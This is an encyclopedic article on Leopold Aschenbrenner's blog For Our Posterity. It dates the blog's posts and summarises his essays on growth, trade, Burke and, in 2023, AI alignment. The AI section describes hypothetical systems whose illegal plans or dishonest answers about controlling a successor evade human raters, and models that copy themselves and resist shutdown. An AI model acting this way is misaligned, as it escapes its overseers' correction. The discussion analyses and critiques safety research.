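# For Our Posterity: Leopold Aschenbrenner's blog, 2020 to 2024

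## What was For Our Posterity, and when did its author post?

For Our Posterity is the personal blog of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German-born researcher and investor. Most readers know him for *Situational Awareness*, his 165-page series of essays on artificial intelligence, published in June 2024. He was writing the blog by the autumn of 2020, while still an undergraduate at Columbia University. The early posts deal with television, trade with China, European politics, economic growth and duties to later generations. He returned in the spring of 2023 with three essays on AI. After that, the blog only carried notices of work he had published elsewhere.

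The blog is small. On 17 November 2026 Aschenbrenner's homepage listed fifteen entries: seven essays, two reading lists, two links to podcasts and four announcements. The early essays are short, with estimated reading times of four minutes for a complaint about Netflix and eleven for an essay on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century political writer. He wrote them for people he knew as much as for the public. He thanks other young writers for comments on drafts and asks readers to email him their book recommendations.

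### The name and the self-description

The name comes from the 1787 Preamble to the US Constitution, which says the Constitution is meant in part to "secure the Blessings of Liberty to ourselves and our Posterity". Aschenbrenner leaves out "ourselves" on his homepage, where he writes, "My aspiration is to secure the blessings of liberty for our posterity." He also found the word in Burke, whose line "People will not look forward to posterity, who never look backward to their ancestors" is the subtitle of his essay on Burke.

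The rest of the homepage is a short account of his career, starting with the most recent work. He founded an investment firm focused on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can). Before that he worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. "In a past life" he researched economic growth at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford institute for philosophy and economics. His interests run "from First Amendment law to German history to topology", though he now mostly thinks about AI. In November 2026 the homepage still described the firm as "recently" founded, so the text is probably about two years old. It omits one employer, the FTX Future Fund, which opened and closed during the gap between his 2021 and 2023 posts.

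### Columbia to OpenAI

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia at 15 and graduated in 2021, at 19, as valedictorian. Much of what he blogged about in those years came from his courses and fellow students. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*, a long interview from 2021, he said that he had discovered economics only at the end of his first year, and that it changed his opinions on other things. A course by the historian Adam Tooze taught him pre-1900 German history, which his German school had mostly skipped. He also thought he had probably spent too long on his grades, and that he would have learned more from research, or "even just like blogging or tweeting".

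His first outside support came through a paper he wrote as a student on economic growth and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution and runs a grant program for individuals called Emergent Ventures, linked to the paper and asked anyone who knew the author to put them in touch. Aschenbrenner told Yeoh that he wrote to Cowen, who asked a few emails later whether he could come to Washington that same day. The trip turned out to be for the conference for Emergent Ventures grantees, and Cowen gave him a grant as well to make things fair. Aschenbrenner placed this a year and a half to almost two years before the interview, so in the second half of 2019. He later used part of the money to go to the San Francisco Bay Area.

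Cowen also influenced his decision not to become an academic. Marginal Revolution's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024) quotes a later podcast in which Aschenbrenner recalls that Cowen took him aside, called him one of the best young economists he had met, and advised him to skip graduate school.

By the time he graduated, he was a researcher at GPI and expected to spend the next year as a research fellow at Forethought, an organization that works on similar questions. Both belong to the world of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. Aschenbrenner contributed to that world by co-writing parts of *What We Owe The Future*, the longtermist book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He was also a critic of it. When he posted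 the Yeoh interview on his own site as *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*, he listed "Effective Altruism as a (defective) religion" among its topics.

In 2022 Aschenbrenner joined the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking body that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November. Aschenbrenner and the rest of the fund's team resigned, and the fund ended. Aschenbrenner's next known employer was OpenAI.

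The date Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI affects how to read his three AI essays of 29 March and 6 April 2023. They concern alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what its operators intend, and a complaint about the state of that work means something different from an employee of a leading AI company than from an unaffiliated economist. The encyclopedia article *Leopold Aschenbrenner* lists him at OpenAI from 2023 to 2024 but does not give the month he joined, so the date remains unsettled. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, three months after the last essay, so he did not write them as a member of that team. He could still have held another post at the company when he wrote them, or have been about to take one.

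### Dating the posts

The homepage doesn't show dates for its entries, but in both of its lists, "Featured Posts" and "Recent Posts", the entries with known dates run from newest to oldest. An undated entry was therefore very likely posted after the entry below it and before the one above it. The order doesn't show whether an entry in one list was posted before an entry in the other.

The earliest For Our Posterity post with a firm date is the essay *Europe's Political Stupor*, which Aschenbrenner wrote just after the American election of 2020. *Has European politics been asleep at the wheel since WWII?* (2020), a New Savanna blog post of 26 November, quotes the essay at length and dates it to 23 November. A link to his article for the magazine *Works in Progress* on the risks of economic stagnation appears directly below the essay, so the link is probably a little older.

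The best clue to the date of *Against Netflix* is Aschenbrenner's remark in it that the journalist Matthew Yglesias "just wrote an excellent book". This must be *One Billion Americans*, which argues for a much larger US population. Axios' *The argument for a billion Americans* (2020) presented the book as new on 12 September 2020, and it went on sale on 15 September, according to Hickey's *Matt Yglesias on One Billion Americans*. The post therefore probably dates from autumn 2020. Aschenbrenner adds that the book partly inspired his "last post", but neither of the other two entries that probably date from 2020 seems to fit, since one is about European politics and the other is about whether growth is dangerous. The most likely explanation is that the homepage no longer lists that post, in which case the blog once had at least sixteen entries.

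*The Economics of Decoupling* refers to the Trump administration's tariffs on China in the past tense. This is consistent with a date after January 2021 but doesn't establish one, since the tariffs began in 2018 and Aschenbrenner could have written the same sentence before Trump left office. The post's place in the list, above *Against Netflix* and below the Yeoh interview, is better evidence. The interview dates from after Aschenbrenner's graduation, since Yeoh says that he graduated "this year", and it is listed below *What I've Been Reading (June 2021)* (Aschenbrenner 2021). Only May or June 2021 fits both facts.

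The length of the later gap in posting depends on when two undated posts were published. The first, *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, is an annotated list of the growth economist's work. It includes a tweet of Aschenbrenner's from 1 June 2021, so he cannot have finished it before that day. In the June reading list, he writes that a book on falling birth rates "inspired one of my favorite Chad Jones papers". The phrase nearly matches the title of the Jones post, which suggests that he had just published that post or was working on it.

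The other is the essay on Burke, Aschenbrenner's *Burkean Longtermism*. It is probably later than the Jones list, because it stands above it, and it must be older than March 2023, when *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (2023) quoted it as something he had written "a couple of years ago". The essay uses the phrase "the long arc of time" several times, and the June reading list uses it too, in a remark about Mormons and genealogy. This is weak evidence for the summer of 2021, since a writer can reuse a favorite phrase for years, and the essay may well date from later in 2021.

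The later posts are easier to date. Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) and a second AI essay both appeared on 29 March 2023, and a reply to Cowen followed on 6 April. Two entries concern projects that OpenAI made public in December 2023, but the entries have no fixed date. The last two entries, from June 2024, point to *Situational Awareness* and to an interview about it, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, which came out on 4 June.

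| Date | Entry | Kind | How firm is the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 23 November 2020 | *The Risks of Stagnation* | Announcement (article in *Works in Progress*) | Inferred from list order |
| 23 November 2020 | *Europe's Political Stupor* | Essay | Firm |
| Probably autumn 2020 | *Against Netflix* | Essay | Inferred from the Yglesias book |
| Between *Against Netflix* and June 2021 | *The Economics of Decoupling* | Essay | Inferred from list order |
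| May or June 2021 | *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me* | Podcast link | Inferred from his graduation and list order |
| June 2021 | *What I've Been Reading (June 2021)* | Reading list | Month firm, day unknown |
| 1 June 2021 or later, probably that summer | *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* | Reading list | Earliest date firm |
| After the Jones list, probably 2021 | *Burkean Longtermism* | Essay | Inferred from list order and a later quotation |
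| 29 March 2023 | *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* | Essay | Firm |
| 29 March 2023 | *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment.* | Essay | Firm |
| 6 April 2023 | *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* | Essay | Firm |
| December 2023 or soon after | *Weak-to-strong generalization* | Announcement | Inferred from OpenAI's release |
| December 2023 or soon after | *Superalignment Fast Grants* | Announcement | Inferred from OpenAI's release |
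| June 2024 | *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS: The Decade Ahead* | Announcement | Month firm, day unknown |
| 4 June 2024 or soon after | *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* | Podcast link | Earliest date firm |

### Bursts and silences

Eight of the fifteen entries probably date from 2020 and 2021, and up to five of those from the few weeks around his graduation. Even then he posted irregularly. At the end of the essay on Europe, he said he hoped to come back to German politics "in a later post", but no such post is on the homepage.

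The gap in posting between the reading list of June 2021 and the first AI essays lasted at most about 21 months. It would be about 15 months if *Burkean Longtermism* went up at the very end of 2021, and could be shorter still if Aschenbrenner has since removed a post. Either way, the listed entries skip all of 2022, including his time at the Future Fund. He had not stopped writing altogether, since MacAskill's book came out in August 2022 with contributions from him.

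Aschenbrenner then published the three AI essays within nine days, and they were his last essays on the blog itself. OpenAI released the two projects he announced there about eight months later, and the entries for *Situational Awareness* followed about six months after that.

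## What did the essays of 2020 and 2021 argue?

Most of the early essays are about stagnation. Aschenbrenner saw it in how students spend their evenings and in European parliaments, and he used some mathematics to work out how it might affect humanity's chances of survival. The essay on trade with China is about a different subject, but like the others it expresses distrust of official planning.

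### Television and Europe

In *Against Netflix*, Aschenbrenner asks talented people to stop watching television. He doesn't mind retirees watching, since better shows simply benefit them. But when students and writers watch, he argues, everyone else loses the work those people would have produced in that time. He compares modern shows to alcohol, because many people don't stop at one episode and may find abstinence easier than moderation. He offers little evidence beyond a tweet by Yglesias, who said he finished his book by not watching much TV for six months, and his own observation that some fellow students at Columbia built an identity around bingeing. A student who cancels Netflix may also turn to another screen instead of writing.

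The essay on Europe tries to explain why German media covered the American election of 2020 about as heavily as a German one, and why more Germans would recognize Amy Coney Barrett, then a new US Supreme Court justice, than any judge on their own Constitutional Court. Aschenbrenner argues that Europeans follow American politics because it offers the contest their own politics lacks. In Germany, he says, voters have almost no say. The same centrist parties form one coalition after another, their leaders settle policy among themselves, and most Germans under 30 could remember no chancellor but Angela Merkel. He thinks Europeans also absorb the views of the American left, which dominates the newspapers, universities and film studios they look to. He suggests that the resulting uniformity slowed the West's response to COVID-19, while South Korea, Taiwan and China ignored the Western consensus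 against masks and travel bans.

The pandemic is weak support for this, because Australia and New Zealand consume a lot of American media and both contained the virus in 2020. His political warning has held up better. He wrote that an authoritarian might offer voters a real choice if the mainstream kept denying them one. In the German election of February 2025, the far-right AfD came second with about a fifth of the vote.

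### Which imports from China are dangerous?

*The Economics of Decoupling* is about the US's reliance on China for goods it would need in a war with China. Aschenbrenner thinks free-trade economists dismiss this problem too quickly. He argues that offshoring adds only a few percent to GDP, which is small compared with the harm of losing a world war. He also notes that Japan's economic dependence on the US did not prevent war between them.

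Aschenbrenner defines the vulnerability of an import as the damage that would result if the supply stopped. It depends on how essential the good is and how hard it would be to make at home. Americans spend far less on Chinese rare earths than on Chinese toys, but they could do without Rubik's cubes much more easily than without rare earths, which go into computers. The dollar volume of trade therefore doesn't measure vulnerability.

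Economists have a measure that fits better, the elasticity of import demand: the percentage by which purchases of an import change when its price rises by 1%. If a good is essential, buyers go on paying as the price climbs. If American factories can't expand, buyers go on importing. Demand for the import is then inelastic. A textbook identity puts the two parts together (ignoring signs):

elasticity of import demand = (total use × elasticity of demand + home output × elasticity of home supply) ÷ imports

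A general tariff works badly on this measure, because it mostly cuts the imports that buyers can easily replace or give up. "Buy American" rules have the same flaw. If 75% of a product's value must be American, the foreign 25% will be the parts that are hardest to make at home.

A government board could subsidize the obvious cases, but Aschenbrenner doubts that it would find an overlooked $5 microchip part several suppliers down the chain. He would instead cut imports of every product by the same percentage and auction the import licenses. Buyers would bid most for licenses to import goods they can't replace, so the government could identify vulnerable goods by comparing the price of each license with the price of the good. It could then tax imports of those goods or subsidize their production in America.

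This illustration uses invented, constant elasticities of −4 for toys and −0.2 for a critical component, and assumes that importers pass on a tariff in full. A 25% tariff multiplies purchases by 1.25 raised to the power of the elasticity. A quota that cuts purchases by 10% multiplies the price, including the license, by 0.9 raised to the power of one over the elasticity.

| | Toys | Critical component |
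|---|---|---|
| Fall in imports under a 25% tariff | about 59% | about 4% |
| Fall in imports under a 10% quota | 10% | 10% |
| Rise in price under a 10% quota | about 3% | about 69% |

The tariff more than halves toy imports but barely reduces imports of the component. Under the quota, a $5 component would cost about $8.50, so even officials who had never heard of it would see that something was wrong.

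But a high license price can be a false alarm. American factories may be able to make a good in an emergency but choose not to in peacetime because wages are too high. Aschenbrenner concedes this but argues that labor costs no longer explain most production in China. He cites a remark Steve Jobs made to Barack Obama about iPhones, but a single product is weak evidence for a claim about most production.

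His opening example, the shortage of N95 masks during the pandemic, shows how a low price could also mislead. In 2019 few people wanted more masks, so a license to import them might well have been cheap. Peacetime bids reflect peacetime needs, and they reflect the harm of losing the first 5 or 10% of a supply, which may be a poor guide to the harm of losing all of it.

A quota is also difficult in practice, because it needs a list of products, and a part that nobody has thought about probably has no customs category of its own. Importers would first cut the dispensable goods in the same category and keep buying the part.

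Quotas also have drawbacks. An American chipmaker would pay 69% more for the component while its foreign rivals paid the old price, and China could retaliate. Aschenbrenner also suggests restricting random imports at random times, modeled on Chaos Monkey, a software practice in which engineers shut down servers to see whether the system copes. Firms would respond by holding larger stocks, which is partly the aim but costs them money. The proposal is more convincing as a brief, small test than as a standing policy. He calls the quotas a "stress test", and his example is a cut to 95% of last year's imports.

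### Growth and the odds of survival

The most influential idea of these years is that ending economic growth is more dangerous than continuing it. It appears on the blog only as a link and an excerpt, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*. Aschenbrenner is responding to the view, which he associates with Greta Thunberg, that safety requires an end to growth. He agrees that new technology brings new dangers, such as engineered pathogens, but argues that a society that stops growing keeps the dangers it already has until one of them destroys it, while a society that keeps growing becomes rich enough to care about safety. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) called the article "very useful". The blog post also includes a July 2021 tweet in which Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, recommends the article, so Aschenbrenner either edited the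 post or published it later than its place in the list suggests.

Suppose humanity runs a 1% risk of extinction every year until it is rich enough to remove the danger. If that takes 100 years, its chance of survival is about 37%. If faster growth cuts the time to 50 years and the yearly risk stays at 1%, the chance rises to about 61%. But if doubling the pace also doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the chance is about 36%, roughly the same as with slower growth.

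In the paper behind the article, the yearly risk does rise at first. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, gives the hazard rate, the risk of an existential catastrophe at a given moment, as

δ = k × C^ε ÷ H^β

C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods (pollution control, secure laboratories, locks on nuclear weapons) and k is a constant. The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β sets how strongly safety goods lower it. He uses totals because a nuclear winter depends on the number of weapons, not on weapons per person. The chance that humanity survives for good depends on the area under the curve of δ over time.

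If the share of resources going to safety never changed, C and H would grow together, and whether the risk rose or fell would depend on which exponent was larger. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger, because technological danger has grown along with output over the past century, even though spending on safety rose from almost nothing. If ε is larger, the risk rises until people choose to spend a larger share on safety.

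People value safety more as they grow richer, because they gain little from more consumption but lose a great deal by dying. In Aschenbrenner's paper, a year of life is worth 4 times annual consumption today, or $80,000 for someone who consumes $20,000. If consumption rises to $80,000, his utility function with the same settings makes a year of life worth 10 times annual consumption, or $800,000. This happens even if nobody cares about future generations. The idea comes from Chad Jones, whose *Life and Growth* compares an economy's choice to choosing between driving slowly and safely and driving fast and recklessly. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, on For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner pays tribute to this body of theory, which he considers some of the "most beautiful" on long-run growth.

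As a result, risk rises and then falls. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts from a yearly risk of 0.1% today, humanity has a 19.3% chance of surviving for good. Thirty years of faster population growth, which drives economic growth in the model, raise that chance to 20.8%. A temporary boom followed by a slump lowers it by about 0.17 percentage points, because the boom and slump add risk without leaving anyone permanently richer.

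He acknowledged that the curve takes centuries to turn, so nobody can test it soon. Even hundreds of years after the speedup, an observer would see only that faster growth had raised the risk. If ε exceeds β by too much, catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does, a case he found "surprisingly possible" on the evidence. The abstract of the 2019 draft mentions this case, but the abstract of the GPI version, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), leaves it out.

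The best criticism came from the EA Forum, where Aschenbrenner had posted the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, as leopold (2019). A commenter quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who objected that the model treats the world's spending on safety as a single collective decision. A world that could decide that way would have no nuclear arsenals and would have stopped COVID-19 at the start. In the real world, each country bears only part of the damage it risks causing, and even rich countries fear falling behind their rivals. Aschenbrenner had admitted in the draft that actual spending was unlikely to be optimal, but he still used the optimum as a rough proxy for it.

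Some evidence suggests that richer societies do turn toward safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But health spending mostly protects the person who receives it, while Shulman's objection concerns dangers that everyone shares and nobody wants to pay to reduce alone.

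Another commenter asked why the graphs covered centuries when people worried about AI usually thought about the next 20 to 100 years. In Aschenbrenner's own simulation, faster growth raises the risk over the next hundred years. A reader who otherwise defended the model granted that if AI came within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits would never arrive. The same commenter cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. Drawing faster means reaching the fatal ball sooner, without making it any less likely.

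Philip Trammell, the Oxford economist who had supervised the draft, later rebuilt the model with Aschenbrenner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the hazard rate depend on the level of technology, A, and on x, the fraction of possible consumption that society allows itself:

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology, and greater wealth leads society to choose a lower x. In their simulation, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. A permanent leap skips part of the curve, so it lowers the total risk wherever humanity is on it. This addresses the concern of a reader in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, who feared that speeding up would backfire if humanity were still early on the curve.

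The urn argument is harder to answer. If the danger comes from inventing technologies and not from having them, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth has an ambiguous effect on risk, and that complete stagnation would be safest. Policy can make faster growth the safer choice, but only under certain conditions. They also accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their main result, which is close to Shulman's point. The following year, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argued more modestly than the slogan of 2020 that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive". This is compatible with wanting growth to slow down.

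Economists writing about AI now use the paper as a reference point. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) credits it and Jones with the result that growth makes safety more valuable relative to consumption when people care less about extra consumption as they get richer. The result does not hold in the 2026 paper's own model, which gives each unit of services the same weight at every date.

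### Burkean longtermism

*Burkean Longtermism* defends growth on different grounds. Aschenbrenner had friends who were "hardcore" longtermists and thought about quintillions of people spread across the galaxy. He shared their concern for the future, but argued that people should care about their descendants because they have inherited something from their ancestors and owe it to those who come next. His example was his great-grandmother, who was born in Germany in 1934, saw the firebombing of Dresden, and lived through postwar hunger and East German communism.

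Aschenbrenner takes from Burke a strong presumption in favor of inherited customs and institutions. Later generations have rejected many of their ancestors' firmest beliefs and will reject many of ours, so he distrusts conclusions that rest on reason alone. He distrusts grand plans for the distant future even more, since a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have decided to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. He would rather rely on competition, experiment and the correction of errors. He would also promote what has done good over long periods, such as economic growth, and guard against the old dangers of war, plague and tyranny.

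In practice this means resisting authoritarian China, sustaining growth and worrying about falling birth rates. It also means protecting religious groups that live apart from the mainstream, since they try out other ways of life. The fear about birth rates has a basis in the growth theory he admired. In his 2019 model, as in Jones's work, long-run growth is proportional to population growth, so it stops when the population stops growing. He adds that a childless society may lose interest in the future.

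In his reading list of June 2021, Aschenbrenner raises some doubts that the essay leaves out. Tyler Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* argues that small gains in growth compound into enormous ones over time. Aschenbrenner points out that in the best growth models, almost any policy raises the level of income once without changing its growth rate, so the gains don't compound. He accepts Cowen's reply that other models might be right. His own risk model gives a different reason to value a one-time gain, which is that permanently richer people spend more on safety. The list also shows how new religion was to him, since he had grown up in a secular household and called religion probably the most important force he understood least.

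The clearest published response to the essay, Richard Fisher's *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it*, was friendly. Fisher argues for a broad "long-mindedness" with many historical roots and presents Aschenbrenner as someone who wanted longtermists to think more like heirs and ancestors.

Aschenbrenner also describes an "irony of longtermism," in which people who set out to protect the next billion years end up absorbed in near-term matters such as making sure AI goes well. He hoped that Burkean longtermists would be more patient. But if AI could destroy humanity within decades, concern for the distant future requires working on it now. His complaint holds only if the danger is small or far off, and he doesn't argue in the essay that it is.

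The same gap weakens his appeal to history. Past experience is a good guide to plagues and tyrants because there have been many of them. It helps much less with an unprecedented technology, and error correction fails if the first error is extinction. His own paper adds to the difficulty, because anyone judging by the historical record in it would conclude that growth was making humanity less safe. Only an abstract model shows why that conclusion might be wrong, and his essay on Burke warns against trusting that kind of reasoning.

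## What did the three AI essays of spring 2023 argue, and how have they held up?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and an open letter asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful for six months. Aschenbrenner had earlier listed making AI go well among the near-term worries that distracted longtermists from the long view, but now it became his only subject. He argued that the problem of controlling very capable AI was solvable, that hardly anyone was working on it properly, and that the United States should fix this while staying ahead of China.

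### Too few people on the hard part

Aschenbrenner begins *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* by admitting that he used to think plenty of people worked on AI safety, until he saw the field up close. By his rough estimates of March 2023, the world had about 300 full-time alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. At OpenAI, about 7 of some 400 staff worked on aligning systems smarter than people. He guessed 10 to 20 out of more than 1,000 at DeepMind, and 20 to 30 out of a little over 100 at Anthropic, which he thought was doing best. He didn't blame OpenAI, which "from my understanding" wanted to hire more such people but couldn't find them. That phrase suggests he hadn't yet joined the company, but doesn't prove it.

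The ratio of about 300 to 1 is less reliable than it looks, because Aschenbrenner counted everyone else in machine learning as working to make AI more powerful. Charlie Guthmann, a reader on the EA Forum, described a friend whose doctorate was about how AI systems behave in situations unlike their training data. The friend barely knew about effective altruism and would never have called himself a safety researcher, but his work sounded to Guthmann a lot like safety research.

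Aschenbrenner thought even the 300 mostly avoided the central problem of how to align systems more capable than the people who supervise them. He called this problem scalable alignment. Companies trained chatbots such as ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. He thought this worked well on the models of the time.

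His example of where it fails is a future "GPT-7" that helps run a business. The model proposes a long series of actions and a lot of code, and the owner wants to know whether any of it is illegal, but nobody can follow the plan well enough to tell. A rater would score an illegal plan the same as a legal one, or higher if it looked more profitable, so training would not discourage lawbreaking and might reward it.

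He worried more about a GPT-7 that designs its own successor and a method for controlling that successor, both too complex for people to check. Engineers could ask GPT-7 whether the method works, but they couldn't tell whether the answer was honest. He expected most of the danger to come from such successors, and thought AI might go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year.

Aschenbrenner criticized almost all existing alignment research. He respected Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was looking for a mathematical solution, but pointed out that progress in AI had come from experiments and crude tricks, not sophisticated theory. He was even more skeptical of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's abstract work on decision theory. He compared mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer neural networks, to doing particle physics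 to make a nuclear reactor safe two hours before someone switches it on.

The companies' plan was to push RLHF as far as it would go, then use AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones (scalable oversight) and to do alignment research. Aschenbrenner considered this the most plausible plan and thought it embarrassing that nobody had a better one. The plan depended on companies performing very well in a hectic final period, and it could easily end with a model that seemed safe but that nobody could vouch for.

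He was still optimistic about alignment. So little good work had gone into it that he saw the lack of progress as almost no evidence of how hard it was, and AI models had become good enough to experiment on. He wanted researchers to think of methods that might work on superhuman systems and then test them on current ones.

His model for this was a method by Collin Burns, who helped him write the essay. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and recorded the language model's internal activity on both. They then trained a small program, called a probe, to convert that activity into a probability that each statement was true. The probe learned by minimizing

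[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The left-hand term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the right-hand term penalizes probabilities close to 0.5. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, so the method could in principle work on questions that no person can answer.

The method turned out to have a serious flaw. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the formula just as well. When the researchers added one of two random words to each question, the probe could detect the word instead of truth. This counts against the method Aschenbrenner admired but supports his way of working, since experiments on existing models helped expose the problem within about a year.

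In the footnotes he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 20 years at about 5%, which he called "incredibly high". He also doubted that AI would automate everything. Earlier technologies had automated closer to 90% of the work, and he thought only 100% automation, including all of scientific research, would have unparalleled consequences. His 5% estimate therefore includes a good chance that full automation doesn't happen. If full automation had a 50% chance of arriving in those 20 years, and all the danger came from it, a 5% risk overall would mean a 10% risk once it arrived.

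### Why someone who only wants to win should pay for safety

The companion essay, *Want to win the AGI race?*, is for people who don't care much about the 5%. Aschenbrenner argues that they should fund alignment anyway, because the public won't let them release a powerful AI without it.

Aschenbrenner expected the response to AI to follow the pattern of COVID-19. In February 2020 he and others despaired that nobody was paying attention to the virus, and a few weeks later America locked down. For AI, he predicted frightening demonstrations, front-page stories, worried employees, and national security officials realizing that a company owned something more powerful than nuclear weapons. He asked whether anyone would be allowed to deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Since the companies' plans would probably leave the safety of their systems in doubt until very late, alignment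 could become the "binding constraint", an economist's term for the limit that holds someone back. A company would then gain a great deal from proving its model safe, because a more capable model would be no use to it until it could be released.

Aschenbrenner says a solution would be extremely valuable commercially even if public resistance were a serious barrier in only half of all possible futures. He also notes the awkward consequence that companies might then keep their alignment methods secret from one another.

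Aschenbrenner concedes that the public reaction would probably be a "dumpster-fire", and this weakens his case more than he acknowledges. A company has to satisfy whoever can stop it, and if those people can't tell a real solution from a reassuring presentation, the presentation is easier to produce. A reader on the online forum LessWrong made a similar point in a comment on Aschenbrenner's first essay, predicting "ineffective legislation dictated by Big tech". Another reader replied that most critics of the COVID comparison had missed its point, which was that society would react at all.

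### The argument with Tyler Cowen

Cowen, who had given Aschenbrenner his first grant, set out his position in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Most living Americans, he writes, have known only American dominance and an absence of radical technological change, and AI is about to end at least the latter. He argues that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific revolution but also religious wars and the writings of Hitler, and that anyone replaying history would still want it. Cowen thinks AI is just as unpredictable, so every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He particularly distrusts long arguments for doom, because destruction is much easier to describe than all the ways a society might hold together.

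He anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground wasn't an option, because the quiet period was ending anyway, China might build AI if America waited, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. America should therefore "take the plunge" and at least get the benefits. He supported work on alignment and had paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures.

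Cowen's argument is weak where it goes from "every scenario is unlikely" to not worrying much about any of them. A hundred different disasters, each with a probability of 0.1%, add up to about a 10% chance of disaster. His point that stopping may be impossible is stronger, and Aschenbrenner largely accepts it.

*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* gives Aschenbrenner's side of a debate the two men had at an Emergent Ventures conference. Because Cowen wanted historical reasoning, Aschenbrenner compares AGI to a weapon. A country with 100 million artificial researchers could have them design a bioweapon, so he tells readers to think of "nukes, but 10x". He draws two lessons from the Cold War. One is that the free world must get the weapon first, a conviction he traces to growing up in Berlin with one parent from each side of the Wall. The other is that it must keep reliable control of the weapon,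 because false alarms brought the nuclear powers close to accidental war. Engineers did not yet know how to control a superhuman AI that reliably.

Cowen claims that nobody can predict such things. Aschenbrenner replies that Cowen had said the same about AI progress a year earlier and had been wrong. The people who had been right, such as the builders of GPT-3 who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, were worried about alignment. Their record deserves some weight, but predicting that larger models will perform better is easier than predicting whether anyone will solve an open problem.

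His policy also draws on the pandemic, when he thought vaccines had offered an alternative to both permanent lockdown and letting the virus spread. He wanted an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, named after the American vaccine program, with billions of dollars and the best machine-learning researchers. Private money could pay for it. Meanwhile, AI companies would agree to let independent auditors test new models before release. If a model could help build bioweapons, or copy itself across the internet and resist shutdown, the company would hold it back until it passed safety checks. He preferred this to early regulation, which he expected officials to write badly, but he thought governments might later adopt the procedures that had worked.

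He opposed the six-month pause because he thought companies would use the time to prepare a bigger training run and soon make up much of the delay. He also thought alignment research was going too badly to benefit much from a few extra months. Current models weren't yet catastrophically dangerous, he argued, and a false alarm might use up a chance to slow down that America would need later. He expected a lasting halt to be unstable, since better chips and algorithms were making it easier every year for someone else to catch up.

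Aschenbrenner's plan is for America to reach AGI first and also to hold back any model that fails its checks, but he doesn't say which goal should take priority if China is close behind and alignment is still unsolved. He could leave the question open because he believed China was a few years behind.

The essay ends by asking Cowen for his own proposals, but he is not known to have answered it point by point. He didn't change his mind. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recorded the following month or shortly before, he argued that the worriers still had to make a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk. That complaint applies much less to Aschenbrenner, who had proposed private funding and voluntary audits.

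### What the critics said

The first essay was popular on the EA Forum, scoring 330 against 56 for its companion, and a moderator featured it. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, called that a bad decision. He thought Aschenbrenner caricatured other people's work and relied on having seen things up close instead of answering their arguments. He also found an inconsistency in the case for experiments. Aschenbrenner assumes that superhuman AI will fail in similar ways to current models when he is being optimistic, but that it will fail differently when he explains why RLHF won't work. If the failures are similar, researchers can study them now, but if they aren't, success on current models may prove little. Kulveit suspected that the problems would change fairly gradually as AI improved, but that many solutions that rely on human supervision would suddenly stop working.

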